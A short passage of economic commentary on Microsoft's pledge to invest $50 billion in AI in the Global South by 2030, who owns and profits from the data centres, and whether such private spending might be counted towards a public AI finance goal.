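Microsoft said in New Delhi that it was on course to invest $50 billion in AI in the Global South by 2030, more than sixteen times what Guterres asked for. The company will own the data centres and charge for their use, and it will build where it expects customers, which favours India over Malawi. If governments ever set a goal for AI finance, donors may still want to count such investment towards it, as they count some private investment in climate projects towards climate finance.
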